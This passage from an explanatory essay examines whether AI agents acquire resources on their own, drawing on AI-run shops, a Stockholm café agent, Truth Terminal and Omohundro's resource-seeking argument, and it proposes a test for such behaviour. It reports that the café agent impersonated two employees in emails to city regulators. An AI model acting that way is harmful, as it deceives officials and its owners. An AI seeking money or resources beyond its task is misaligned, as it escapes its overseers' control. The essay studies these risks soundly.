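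Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had grown into shops and cafés within a year. In San Francisco, the company's founders signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their instruction was again to turn a profit. According to *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Luna chose the goods and designed the brand, and the founders only watched.

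An AI agent running a café in Stockholm took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. Some customers may well have come to see the AI. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also reports that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

These businesses come closer to the full chain than Truth Terminal did. The agents chose their own means, sold things to real people, and could spend money without asking. The impersonation is the most worrying detail, because the owners presumably didn't want it. It suggests that an agent with an ordinary commercial aim may act dishonestly when it is convenient.

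People set the aim in each case and supplied the lease and the starting capital. A shop that earns money for its owners isn't evidence of an AI acquiring resources for itself. It would be evidence if an agent began withholding money or spending it on something its owners hadn't asked for.

Lobstar Wilde is the closest case to a version of Truth Terminal in which the model controls the wallet. It sent all its memecoins to a man who told it a story about a sick uncle, and control of money is of little use to an agent that anyone can persuade to give it away.

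### What more capable models change

Greater capability strengthens the middle of the chain most. Better models are more persuasive, commit simulated fraud more successfully and can run a shop, at least for a while. Earlier agents often failed because they were gullible or lost track of their own balance, and those faults will probably become rarer. Skeptics argue that a person did the difficult parts of Truth Terminal's work. That was a good description of 2024, but it will probably fit fewer cases each year.

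It is less clear that greater capability would lead an AI to seek resources. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would do so, because resources would help it achieve that goal. On this argument, even an AI that cared only about fart jokes would seek money to buy servers and an audience. The argument depends on the system planning ahead, so Truth Terminal is a poor test of it. Its posts about wanting money fit Omohundro's prediction, but a model can also write such posts because its training data contains many stories about ambitious machines.

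A fairer test would give capable agents a goal unrelated to money and a budget that comfortably covers it, then count how often they try to get more. If agents did so under many differently worded instructions, and found new ways when researchers blocked the old ones, they would show the first link of the chain. None of the trials described here could have detected this behavior, because nearly all told the agent to make money or persuade people.

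Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and a modest stream of gifts could keep a persona running indefinitely. But a persona can't easily start or keep running without people. Someone has to open the account, register with X as its manager, rent the server and hand over the keys to a wallet. Luna could run a shop but needed the founders to sign the lease. Givers and customers have to cooperate too, and any of these people can stop cooperating.

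How much protection this offers depends on how willing people are to help, and the Truth Terminal case isn't reassuring. Ayrey built an image generator and Andreessen sent bitcoin gladly, without being tricked, because the persona amused them. Most operators may well refuse to give a model unrestricted control of its money, but if even 1% of the roughly 17,000 agents launched on Virtuals had it, that would be about 170 agents.
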